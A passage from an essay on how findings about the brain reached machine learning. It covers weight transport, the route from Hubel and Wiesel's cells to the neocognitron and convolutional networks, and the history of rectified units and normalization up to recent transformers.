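Adrian's 1926 recordings would have been a good argument for graded units, since a firing rate can rise and fall smoothly. Rosenblatt mentioned such units in 1958 but analyzed only all-or-none ones. So the finding that neurons fire all-or-none, which helped to start the field, may also have delayed backpropagation, the field's most important algorithm. The effect of any delay is hard to estimate, and Liu doubts that anyone could have done much with backpropagation on the computers of the 1970s.

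David Rumelhart wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), based on an interview with their collaborator Jay McClelland, describes how the work came about. Hinton suggested making error reduction an explicit goal, and Rumelhart worked out how to send the error signal backward. They then showed that networks could learn tasks that were impossible with a single layer of adjustable connections. Hinton was doubtful at first, partly because of an argument in Rosenblatt's book, and even afterwards found Boltzmann machines more satisfying.

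These researchers were trying to model the mind, but the brain also influenced them. McClelland had a background in sensory physiology, and recordings from single cells in a cat's cortex had convinced him that perception was continuous and sensitive to context, unlike the rule-based models then popular. This helps explain why he and Rumelhart were working on networks.

Backpropagation is a poor model of how the brain learns, as Rumelhart and colleagues admitted. The best-known objection, which Stephen Grossberg named the weight transport problem in 1987, is that it needs backward connections with the same strengths as the forward ones. A synapse carries signals in only one direction, so information about its strength has no obvious route back to the sending neuron. The timing also differs, because standard backpropagation sends activity forward and then errors back, whereas in the brain,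 as McClelland told Stanford HAI, activity travels both ways.

The weight transport problem may be less serious than it looks. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the matching backward weights with fixed random ones and found that networks could still learn, because the forward weights gradually came into rough agreement with the random ones. The method performed much worse in later tests on harder image-recognition tasks. The brain may still use some approximation of backpropagation. If neuroscientists find it, that will be a case of reverse flow, from machine learning to neuroscience, and the algorithm will have preceded the biological evidence by decades.

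### Which of these lags mean anything

| Starting point | First model | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-none firing, 1914 | McCulloch and Pitts, 1943 | 29 |
| Hebb's theory, 1949 | Rochester and colleagues, 1956 | 7 |
| Long-term potentiation, 1973 | Rochester and colleagues, 1956 | −17 |
| No brain finding | Backpropagation | None |

Only the 29-year lag measures how long a finding about the brain took to reach a model, and much of that delay was a wait for the necessary mathematics. McCulloch recalled that the work needed mathematics that he didn't know but Pitts did, and terminology that Pitts had learned from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. McCulloch and Pitts also related their networks to Alan Turing's definition of computation, which was then seven years old. There is no lag to general use to measure, because the leading networks switched to graded units.

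The seven-year lag is also real, but it starts from a theory. It suggests that a clear proposal about learning can become a program quickly once there is a computer to run it on. The lag of −17 years (or −10, counting from Lømo's talk in 1966) only shows that programmers didn't need the experiment. The sixty-odd years from Hebb's book to the success of deep learning in the 2010s include the invention of backpropagation, which LeCun was using to train convolutional networks by 1989, and decades of improvements in computers, so they don't measure how long his idea took to spread.

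Rosenblatt acknowledged his debt to Hebb, so it is fair to credit neuroscience with the idea of storing what a network learns in its weights. But researchers would probably have developed adjustable weights without neuroscience. Astronomers were fitting the coefficients of equations to data by least squares in the early 1800s, and Widrow and Hoff's rule is a step-by-step way of doing the same thing.

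It was not obvious that many simple connected units could recognize a face or understand a sentence. The brain was the only evidence that this was possible, and it gave people a reason to keep working on networks when the results were poor. Neuroscience deserves substantial credit for that and for the basic form of the unit, but very little for the method that lets many layers learn.

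## From receptive fields in the visual cortex to convolutional networks

Rosenblatt's perceptron had random connections from its light sensors, so it had to learn the letter A on the left of its retina and the same letter on the right as two unrelated patterns. Convolutional networks avoid this by applying the same small detectors across the whole image and then discarding some of the information about where each detector responded. Much of this design comes from recordings of cells in the visual cortex of cats, as the engineer who first built it said at the time. This is the clearest transfer from neuroscience to machine learning, although one of the most useful parts of the design matches the brain poorly.

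### Simple and complex cells

In 1953 Stephen Kuffler showed that cells in a cat's retina respond best to small round spots. Light in the center of the receptive field excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. Hubel and Wiesel wanted to know what the cortex does with these signals. They anesthetized cats, gave them a drug to keep their eyes still, and recorded from one cortical cell at a time while shining patterns of light into the eyes. According to Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See* (2021), they had made no progress for a month before their accident with the glass slide.

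Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, described 45 cells. Many had a long, narrow strip in which light excited the cell, with an inhibitory region on either side. One such cell fired strongly at a vertical slit of light 1 degree wide (roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length) and 8 degrees long. It did not respond to the same slit turned horizontal or to a round spot that covered the whole receptive field. The vertical slit fell only on the excitatory strip, whereas the other two shapes also covered the inhibitory regions, which canceled the excitation.

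Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, reported on 303 cells from 40 cats. They called 233 of them simple, because a map of a cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions was usually enough to predict how it would respond to any shape. The other 70 were complex. Small spots usually had little effect on these cells, but a bar or an edge at the right angle made them fire almost wherever it fell in the receptive field. One complex cell responded to vertical edges across a region about 16 degrees long. Tilting the bar by 5 or 10 degrees was enough to markedly weaken another complex cell's response, so Nautilus is wrong to describe complex cells as having no preferred angle.

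Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how the brain might build these cells. Signals from the retina reach the cortex through a relay station, where the cells still prefer round spots. If several relay cells whose preferred spots lie along a straight line excite the same cortical cell, that cell will respond to a line, which makes it a simple cell. If several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions excite another cell, that cell will respond to a line at any of those positions, which makes it a complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel described these schemes as "obviously tentative".

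Hubel and Wiesel noticed that a complex cell is less selective than the cells that supposedly feed it, and thought this might help an animal recognize a shape wherever it appears. They speculated, in terms close to a design for a machine, that a cell at a still higher level could combine several complex cells and respond to a whole shape in many positions. The brain would then not need thousands of cells for each shape, one for each position.

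### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built that machine as a computer simulation. In 1965 he joined an NHK laboratory that investigated how the brain handles sights and sounds. He told Asian Scientist (*The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, 2021) that he had been more interested in brains than in machine learning. By 1975 he had a network called the cognitron that learned to recognize patterns, but it treated a familiar pattern in a new position as a new pattern. Fukushima solved this problem in *Neocognitron* (1980) with a structure based on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, and drew a diagram matching its layers to types of cell in the cortex.

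The neocognitron took a 16-by-16-pixel image as input. Its first layer consisted of S-cells, named after simple cells, each of which received input from a 5-by-5-pixel patch and responded to a particular feature, such as a corner. Fukushima divided the S-cells into 24 groups, which he called planes. The cells in a plane had identical input weights but covered different patches, so each plane detected one feature across the whole image. Sliding one set of weights across an image is called convolution, and later convolutional networks are named after it.

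The S-cells fed into C-cells, named after complex cells. Each C-cell took its input from a small patch of S-cells in a single plane and responded strongly if at least one of them did, a step engineers now call pooling.

A row of five pixels can show how the two steps work together. Suppose the brightnesses are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the detector covers two neighboring pixels with weights of −1 and 1. At its four possible positions it gives 0, 0, 1 and 0, where the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the detector gives 0, 1, 0 and 0. A C-cell that responds when any of the four outputs is active gives the same output both times.

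The neocognitron repeated this pair of steps three times. S-cells in the second stage received input from all 24 planes of C-cells in the first, so they could respond to combinations of features, such as the peak of an A with the two junctions below it. Because the C-cells tolerated small shifts, the features didn't have to be in exactly the right places. Receptive fields grew from stage to stage until each of the 24 cells in the last layer covered the whole image.

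Fukushima trained the network without backpropagation or labels. Each time he presented an image, S-cells with receptive fields in the same area competed, and the one with the largest output won. The winner strengthened its connections from active inputs, much as in Hebb's rule. Every other S-cell in its plane then received the same changes, which kept the copies identical. At most one cell per plane could win at a time, so different planes came to detect different features.

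Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, in random positions. By the end, each digit activated its own single cell in the last layer. The same cell still responded when he moved the digit, distorted it or added some noise. The network learned to recognize all ten digits only if he chose the settings and the order of presentation carefully. He suspected that 24 planes were too few, but his computer didn't have enough memory to test more.

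Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's model, on which he based the neocognitron, "does not hold in its original form", partly because some complex cells get input directly from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex. He also acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses could stay identical across the visual field, as his network required.

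### Zip codes and shared weights

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept the local detectors and the identical copies but trained them with backpropagation. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained on 7,291 digits from US mail envelopes and tested on another 2,007. Other software had already separated the digits and scaled each one to 16 by 16 pixels. The network learned every step from these images to the final answer, including the detectors in its first layer, which the group had chosen by hand in earlier work.

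The first hidden layer had 12 groups of units, now called feature maps, which correspond to Fukushima's planes. Each map was an 8 by 8 grid, so the layer had 12 × 64 = 768 units. Each unit had 25 connections to a 5 by 5 patch of pixels and one for its bias, an adjustable constant that acts like a threshold. That makes 768 × 26 = 19,968 connections. But all 64 units in a map shared the same 25 weights, so the layer had only 12 × 25 = 300 weights to learn. Each unit had its own bias, which brought the number of learned parameters to 300 + 768 = 1,068.

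| First hidden layer with 768 units | Connections | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit receives the whole image | 197,376 | 197,376 |
| Every unit receives a 5 by 5 patch | 19,968 | 19,968 |
| The same, with shared weights | 19,968 | 1,068 |

Local receptive fields cut the number of values the network had to learn by a factor of about 10, and sharing cut it by a further factor of about 19. This matters because a network with a great many values to learn and only 7,291 examples can memorize the examples without learning anything that works on new ones. After training, the network misread about 5% of the test digits. When the group let it reject the roughly 12% hardest to classify, its error rate on the rest fell to 1%.

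The units in this network skipped every other pixel, which reduced the detail about position without separate pooling layers. LeCun's group added layers that averaged neighboring units in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), which brought the design closer to Fukushima's alternating S-cells and C-cells.

In a set of lecture slides, LeCun attributes pooling to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper and lists the neocognitron and his own networks as versions of a "multistage Hubel-Wiesel architecture".

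### AlexNet

For the next two decades, most computer vision researchers relied on features designed by hand, and few expected neural networks to do better on ordinary photographs. They changed their minds after the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The winning network, later known as AlexNet, came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, who describe how it worked in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted 2017).

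AlexNet had five convolutional layers, some followed by pooling, and then three layers in which every unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. It also had a normalization step with a separate connection to neuroscience. It had 60 million weights and biases, about 6,000 times as many as the zip code network. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it with backpropagation on 1.2 million labeled photographs, which they supplemented with random crops and mirror images. Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards.

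The contest allowed each program five guesses per photograph and counted an error if none was right. The Toronto team's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The Toronto team achieved its result by averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network still had an error rate of about 18%. Within a year or two, other groups had adapted the design to tasks such as locating objects in a scene, and convolutional networks became the standard method in computer vision.

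Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, interprets AlexNet's success as evidence that the basic features neuroscientists had found in the visual system could support vision, given suitable learning algorithms and data. The success is good evidence that those features were sufficient, but it doesn't show they were necessary, because the rival programs lacked both AlexNet's resemblance to the cortex and its ability to learn all its features from the data.

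### Eighteen, 27 and 50 years

| Event | Years since 1959 | Years since 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| First model: the neocognitron, 1980 | 21 | 18 |
| First working use: zip codes, 1989 | 30 | 27 |
| Start of general use: AlexNet, 2012 | 53 | 50 |

The usual estimate of about thirty years starts from the 1959 paper. The 1962 paper is a better starting point because it introduced complex cells and the hierarchy, without which a convolutional network would be little more than a set of edge detectors. Hubel and Wiesel found the complex cells experimentally, but the hierarchy was their theory of how the cells were connected.

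The lag to the first model was probably shorter than 18 years. Asian Scientist describes a network that Fukushima built before the cognitron and based on simple and complex cells in the cat. LeCun's slides date Fukushima's work in this line from 1971, which would make the lag nine years. The neocognitron was the first of his models to combine copied detectors, pooling and several stages. By then he also had evidence from the 1970s, when other physiologists reported cells in a monkey's brain that responded to shapes as specific as the silhouette of a monkey's hand, largely regardless of position. Fukushima cited these findings as a reason for extending the hierarchy beyond the levels that Hubel and Wiesel had described.

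Slow communication from neuroscience explains little of the later delays. LeCun's group needed backpropagation, which became widely known only in 1986, and had a working system three years later. AlexNet took another 23 years, largely because it needed faster hardware and larger collections of labeled images. A forecaster who treats the full 50 years as the time engineers need to absorb a finding about the brain would therefore overestimate that time, since most of the delay had other causes.

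### Did the useful part come from the brain?

Gershman says that weight sharing contradicted the recordings, and his evidence comes mainly from Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper. Some of the receptive fields they recorded had a narrow central strip, some had a broad one, and some had just two regions side by side. The fields ranged from about 4 to 10 degrees across, and the cells also differed in which eye they responded to and in their sensitivity to movement. In a 1974 paper that Fukushima didn't cite, Hubel and Wiesel showed that receptive fields get larger away from the center of gaze.

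Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The neocognitron had 24 different detectors at every position, so it would also show variety among cells. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1962 that receptive fields varied greatly in size even among cells recorded in a single pass of the electrode, which would all have responded to nearly the same part of the scene. Exact copying is incompatible only with systematic differences between cells that respond to different parts of the scene. Gershman is right that the growth of receptive fields away from the center of gaze is such a difference. Fukushima could have learned of it from Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, which he cited.

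The idea of copying may still owe something to biology. If a surgeon cuts the nerve from a fish's eye and removes half of the optic tectum, the brain area where the nerve ends, the fibers grow back and squeeze a complete map of the retina into the remaining half. Fukushima cited such experiments in 1980 in support of his assumption, and four decades later he told Asian Scientist that they had inspired him to make the network maintain its shared connections as it learned. The experiments show that growing nerves can keep their connections in order, but not that distant cells learn identical weights.

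In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio credit shared weights to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. They justify sharing weights on the grounds that a detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in the rest. This argument is based on a property of images and requires no knowledge of the visual cortex.

A defender of the transfer can reply that a convolutional network has several other parts. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, traces the hierarchy, local receptive fields, selective cells and pooling to Hubel and Wiesel, and only the feature maps and shared weights to Fukushima. Fukushima's and LeCun's own accounts support this division, so the case easily passes the tests of citation and testimony.

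In 1989, LeCun compared several small networks by training them on 320 handwritten digits and testing them on another 160. A network with one hidden layer and no restrictions on its connections got 87% right. One with two hidden layers and local receptive fields got 88.5%. Sharing weights in the first hidden layer raised this to 94%, and sharing them in both, with more feature maps, raised it to 98.4%. On this small problem, most of the improvement came with weight sharing, the part that fits the brain worst. But the improvement can't be credited to weight sharing alone, because sharing a detector across an image only makes sense if each unit covers a small part of it.

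Engineers copied the arrangement of cells in the cortex, but they did not need to copy the most famous part of the discovery, the cells' preference for edges at particular angles. Many units in AlexNet's first layer learned this preference from photographs, and Lindsay reports that this is typical of trained convolutional networks.

Engineers would probably have found the same arrangement eventually without the recordings from the visual cortex. They were already sliding small edge filters across digital images in the 1960s, and LeCun's group had a purely statistical reason to want fewer parameters to learn. But Fukushima had the whole structure working before backpropagation was popular, and he got there by trying to model the cortex. The recordings therefore probably saved the field some years, though the evidence doesn't show how many.

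### Convolution after the transformer

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision for less than a decade. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and uses attention to relate every patch to every other, however far apart. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, but better when first trained on about 300 million images. This fits xcorr's view that weight sharing across a map is a useful assumption mainly when data is scarce, and the same seems true of local receptive fields.

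Transformers are now widely used in computer vision, including in chatbots that answer questions about pictures. Convolution is still common in phones and cameras, where memory and power are limited, and many systems combine the two methods. In 2022 a modernized convolutional network called ConvNeXt matched the leading vision transformers of similar size, so part of the transformers' advantage came from better training methods and other design details.

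The original vision transformer did not use pooling or small receptive fields, two features derived from research on the cat's visual cortex. It kept weight sharing by processing every patch with the same weights. Some later versions, such as the Swin transformer of 2021, restored local windows and a hierarchy of scales because these reduced the computation needed to process large images.

Neuroscientists have in turn been using convolutional networks to explain the brain. Lindsay describes a 2014 study in which researchers showed the same pictures to monkeys and to various networks. The networks that were better at recognizing objects were also better at predicting how the monkeys' neurons would respond, and later layers matched later stages of the visual system. Vision transformers were an exception, as xcorr pointed out in 2021, because they recognized objects well but were worse at predicting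 the responses of single neurons.

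## Rectification and divisive normalization

Besides its convolutional layout, AlexNet contained two small operations that neuroscientists were already using to describe cells in the visual cortex. Rectification replaces negative numbers with zero. Divisive normalization divides a unit's output by the combined activity of its neighbors. Engineers proposed rectification several times over four decades, for different reasons. They took a form of divisive normalization from neuroscience, dropped it within a few years, and then adopted similar operations that they justified without mentioning the brain.

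### Firing thresholds and max(0, x)

A firing rate can't fall below zero, so extra inhibition can't make a neuron that is already under its threshold any more silent. A common textbook model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, gives the rate as

rate = 1 / (t + τ × ln(V / (V − θ))) if V is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise

Here V is how far the input would raise the voltage above its resting level if the neuron never fired, θ is the height of the threshold above that level, τ measures how slowly the voltage responds, and t is the short pause after each spike. If θ is 15 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds and t is 2 milliseconds, an input of 10 millivolts produces no spikes, while inputs of 20, 30 and 40 millivolts produce about 34, 63 and 88 spikes per second. The curve is flat at first and then nearly straight.

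Rectification simplifies this to max(0, x), where x is the total input minus the threshold. When x is 3, the output is 3, and when x is −3, the output is 0. Engineers call a unit that does this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Physiologists had described simple cells in much the same way by 1978. A weighted sum of light and dark can be negative, but simple cells fire so little at rest that they can't signal a negative number by slowing down. According to *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators* (Heeger, 1993), the cortex can instead use two cells with opposite receptive fields, one for positive values and one for negative values. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Deep learning / 6.2. Rectifiers*, describe a 2016 unit with the same arrangement, whose two outputs are max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its inventors had noticed that networks like AlexNet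 learn many of their first-layer filters in opposite pairs.

### Several inventions of the same unit

The mathematician Alston Householder used a function like max(0, x) in a theory of nerve networks in 1941. Fukushima (1969), in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, put this rectifier into a layered network for vision. The network counts as a transfer from neuroscience to machine learning because he based it on the visual systems of cats and monkeys and intended it as a first step toward a machine that could read handwriting. He kept the rectifier in the neocognitron in 1980, but LeCun's group used tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, in their 1989 zip code reader.

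Historical accounts of the ReLU often start with a computer chip instead. In *Digital selection and analogue amplification coexist in a cortex-inspired silicon circuit* (2000), Richard Hahnloser and colleagues proposed that feedback in the cortex selects which neurons are active, as a digital circuit would, while the selected neurons give a graded response. Rectified units suit this idea because each one is either off or responds linearly to its input. But the chip came 31 years after Fukushima's network, and the two papers that did most to popularize the ReLU cited other work by Hahnloser.

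In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues in LeCun's laboratory at New York University compared combinations of components for recognizing objects. They mostly rectified by taking the absolute value, but they also tried max(0, x), which they called the "positive part". One of their reasons for rectifying was unrelated to neurons. If a detector gives 1 on one side of a line and −1 on the other, averaging the two gives 0 and the line disappears, while averaging their absolute values gives 1. They concluded that rectification combined with local normalization mattered more for accuracy than anything else they tested. With both, a two-stage network with random filters reached almost 63% accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories.

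Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, derived the same function from probability theory. They started with a network of units that switch on or off at random, with odds that depend on the input. To let each unit carry more information, they imagined replacing it with infinitely many copies, each a little harder to switch on than the one before. About five copies switch on when the total input is 5, and almost none when it is −5. The number of active copies follows a smoothed version of max(0, x), so they used a noisy rectifier as a fast approximation. On a test using photographs of toys, a network with one layer of 4,000 such units had an error rate of 17.8%, compared with 23.0% for on-off units. Nair and Hinton remarked that the copies made better models of real neurons, but their derivation didn't depend on this.

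In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) used evidence from neuroscience to argue for rectified units. They compared the integrate-and-fire curve with the activation functions then popular in machine learning, and cited evidence that cortical neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate and that only 1% to 4% of neurons are active at once. Rectified units can output exactly zero, and in the paper's image networks 68% to 83% of their outputs were zero.

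This counts as a transfer by the tests of citation and testimony. But Glorot and colleagues knew of Jarrett's and Nair's results, so the function was already available to them, and neuroscience gave them a reason to take it seriously. The useful part of the biology was that neurons don't fire below a threshold. Glorot and colleagues also tried a closer copy, a rescaled version of the integrate-and-fire curve, and it generalized worse than the functions whose results they published.

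### Ten layers of small slopes

The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is the older S-shaped function most often compared with the rectifier. If its output is s, its slope is s × (1 − s), which is at most 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by one such slope at every layer. After ten layers, the slopes alone have multiplied it by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, so the early layers hardly learn. Larger weights can compensate, but they also tend to push units toward the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is even smaller. An active rectified unit has a slope of 1, so its slope doesn't shrink the error signal, however many layers the network has.

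This calculation slightly overstates the rectifier's advantage, because many engineers had already moved from the sigmoid to tanh. The slope of tanh peaks at 1 when the input is zero and falls to 0.42 at an input of 1. Ten layers with a slope of 0.42 shrink the signal to about one six-thousandth.

An inactive rectified unit has a slope of zero and blocks the error signal, much like the all-or-none units that delayed backpropagation in the 1960s. Glorot and colleagues therefore also tested softplus, a smooth curve that never becomes completely flat. Without pretraining, the plain rectifier beat softplus on all four of their image tests. They guessed that blocked paths do no harm as long as some units in each layer stay active.

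Pretraining was the standard remedy for slow learning at the time. Since 2006, researchers had been preparing deep networks by training each layer on unlabeled data. The table gives error rates for networks with three hidden layers (two for the toys).

| Test | Tanh | Tanh, pretrained | Rectifier | Rectifier, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.57% | 1.16% | 1.43% | 1.20% |
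| Small photographs | 52.62% | 50.79% | 50.86% | 49.96% |
| Distorted characters | 36.46% | 35.89% | 32.64% | 32.86% |
| Toys | 19.29% | 17.66% | 16.40% | 16.46% |

On the last two tests, a rectified network without pretraining beat a tanh network with it. Rectification thus removed most of the need for pretraining, a laborious extra step, at least when labels were plentiful. Pretraining still helped a great deal when Glorot and colleagues used only a small part of the labeled toy pictures.

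The Toronto team then used ReLUs in AlexNet. In one of their experiments, a small convolutional network reached the same training error about six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh. Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues found in *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* (2013) that ReLUs also made speech recognition networks train faster and perform better on new data. ReLUs therefore came into general use around 2012 or 2013.

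### Heeger's normalization model

In recordings from the early 1980s, the responses of simple cells leveled off as the contrast of a picture increased. If a cell only added up its inputs and rectified the total, doubling the contrast would double its response. Physiologists also found that a striped pattern at the wrong angle, which had no effect by itself, could weaken a cell's response to a pattern at the right angle.

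Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that cortical cells inhibit one another in a way that amounts to division. In 1993 he wrote the model as

R = K × A / (σ² + ΣA)

A is the cell's response without normalization. Heeger calculated it by rectifying the weighted sum of the cell's inputs and squaring the result. ΣA is the sum of A over a large pool of cells with different preferences, including the cell itself. K sets the maximum response, and σ sets how much contrast the cell needs to approach it. In his simulations, K was 1 and σ was 0.1.

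Suppose a pool's total activity equals the square of the contrast. Cell 1 prefers the angle of the stripes and supplies half the total. Cell 2 prefers another angle and supplies a tenth.

| Contrast | Cell 1 before | Cell 1 after | Cell 2 before | Cell 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.080 | 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.320 | 0.49 | 0.064 | 0.10 |

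From the top row to the bottom, cell 1's response grows 64-fold before normalization but only doubles after it. Cell 1 responds five times as strongly as cell 2 at every contrast, so the two cells together still signal the angle. Normalization also reproduces the suppression that physiologists had recorded. When a second set of stripes at 20% contrast, which cell 1 does not respond to, appears on top of the first, the pool's total rises from 0.04 to 0.08 and cell 1's response falls from 0.40 to 0.22.

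The 1993 paper used the same equation to explain why physiologists had overestimated cells' responses to stripes drifting opposite to the preferred direction. They had predicted these responses by simple addition from responses to stripes that flicker in place. Flickering stripes are mathematically the sum of two sets of stripes, each at half the contrast, drifting in opposite directions. In Heeger's model, drifting stripes of contrast c add c² to the pool, but flickering ones add only (c/2)² + (c/2)² = c²/2, so drifting stripes cause more suppression.

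Heeger's model is a theory, not a finding, and others had suggested division before him. He credited John Robson's 1988 proposal, among others, and the S-cells in Fukushima's neocognitron already divided their excitation by an inhibitory signal based on the overall strength of their inputs. Heeger's version was the one that spread through neuroscience. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* lists smell, hearing, attention, working memory and decision-making among the areas where researchers have since applied it.

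### Into AlexNet and out again

Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo used divisive normalization in a vision program in 2008 to show that standard tests of object recognition were too easy. Their program imitated only the first stage of the visual cortex, with fixed edge filters, thresholds and division by local activity, but it still beat the leading systems on Caltech-101. Its accuracy fell to nearly chance on a seemingly simpler task, telling cars from planes, once the objects varied enough in position, size and pose. A year later, Jarrett and colleagues cited neuroscience models, including this one, for the normalization step in their networks.

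In AlexNet, local response normalization divided each unit's output by a quantity that depended on the outputs of about five units at the same position in neighboring feature maps:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × Σa²)^0.75

The sum increases the divisor by only about 2% if all five outputs are 10, but by a factor of about 2.6 if they are all 100, so the step mainly restrained very large outputs. The Toronto team described it as a form of lateral inhibition "inspired by the type found in real neurons". They didn't cite Heeger, but they compared the step to Jarrett's, so the idea had come to them at least partly through other engineers.

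Local response normalization lowered AlexNet's error rate by 1.2 percentage points when the network had five guesses and by 1.4 points when it had one. The gain was useful but small compared with the Toronto team's 11-point lead over the runner-up. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford trained an 11-layer network with and without the normalization. The five-guess error was 10.5% with it and 10.4% without it, and the normalization used extra memory and time. They left it out of their deeper networks, which became some of the most widely copied designs in computer vision, and most other engineers soon stopped using it.

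### Batch and layer normalization

A different kind of normalization soon replaced it. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalization, which takes a unit's output for one image, subtracts the average of that unit's outputs across the current training batch, and divides by their standard deviation. Their argument for it was entirely about optimization. They argued that each layer has trouble learning while the layers before it keep changing, and that normalization steadies its inputs. With it, they matched an earlier network's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Their explanation was probably wrong, because researchers at MIT later added noise that made the inputs unsteady again and found that the network still trained quickly.

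Batch normalization works poorly with small batches and with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton proposed layer normalization, which computes the average and standard deviation across all the units in a layer for a single example. If three units give 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.63. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Doubling all three inputs gives the same result. Ba and colleagues also presented their method mainly as a way to speed up training.

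*Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2016) showed that all of these methods fit one formula. Each subtracts an average over one group of outputs and divides by the typical size of another group. Batch normalization takes its groups from many images, layer normalization from a whole layer, and divisive normalization from a unit's neighborhood. The methods also differ in σ, which Heeger's model includes. The standard versions of the newer methods have only a tiny constant in its place, to prevent division by zero. Ren and colleagues improved accuracy by adding a larger σ to batch and layer normalization, along with a penalty that encouraged small outputs. Local divisive normalization did about as well as batch normalization in image classifiers and better in recurrent networks.

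Sharing a formula with divisive normalization doesn't make batch normalization a transfer from neuroscience. Ren and colleagues noticed the resemblance afterwards, and wrote that divisive normalization had "received little attention" in this kind of deep learning. Batch normalization also doesn't match biology, because a neuron has no access to its own responses to a hundred other randomly chosen images, except perhaps through slow adaptation.

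An even closer match appeared in 2019, when Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich simplified layer normalization to save computing time. Their RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides each number x by the square root of the average of x² over the layer. In Heeger's model, a pair of cells with opposite receptive fields contributes x² to the pool, whichever of the two is active. With K equal to 1, the square root of his equation for the active cell is therefore

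√R = x / √(σ² + Σx²)

This is RMSNorm, apart from σ and the use of a sum instead of an average. Neuroscience and machine learning arrived at it almost entirely independently, so this looks like convergence. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) describes layer normalization and RMSNorm as the most widely used kinds of normalization, especially in transformers.

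### What transformers changed

Normalization may turn out to be dispensable after all. Jiachen Zhu, Yann LeCun and three colleagues, in *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), replaced every normalization layer with

y = γ × tanh(αx) + β

The network learns α, β and γ in training. Each number goes through the curve separately, with no pool, average or standard deviation. The curve is tanh because layer normalization in trained transformers turned out to have an S-shaped effect, keeping moderate values roughly in proportion and squashing extreme ones. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (December 2025) describes a large search for a better curve. The best one it found, based on the cumulative form of the bell curve, outperformed layer normalization, RMSNorm and tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences.

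These results suggest that squashing extreme values is much of what normalization does for a transformer. Neurons' responses also level off, but in Heeger's model the leveling depends on the activity of other cells. The 2025 analysis of dynamic activation functions arrived at a curve that divides a number by the square root of the sum of a constant and the number's square, which is the equation above with only the neuron itself in the pool.

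Plain rectification has also become less common. The original transformer of 2017 used ReLUs, but GPT-2, GPT-3 and many other language models switched to the GELU, a smooth curve that multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random number is less than x. An input of 1 gives 0.84, and −1 gives −0.16. Firing rates can't be negative, so the GELU is less biologically realistic than the ReLU. Many later models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a similar curve. Noam Shazeer introduced it in 2020 without a theory of why it worked, and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

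In the early 1990s, Heeger modeled simple cells in the visual cortex with a function he called half-squaring. In 2021, researchers at Google ran an automated search for improvements to the transformer, and one of the most useful was to square the output of the ReLU, which gives the same function. NVIDIA later used squared ReLUs in its Nemotron language models.

### Dating an idea that comes and goes

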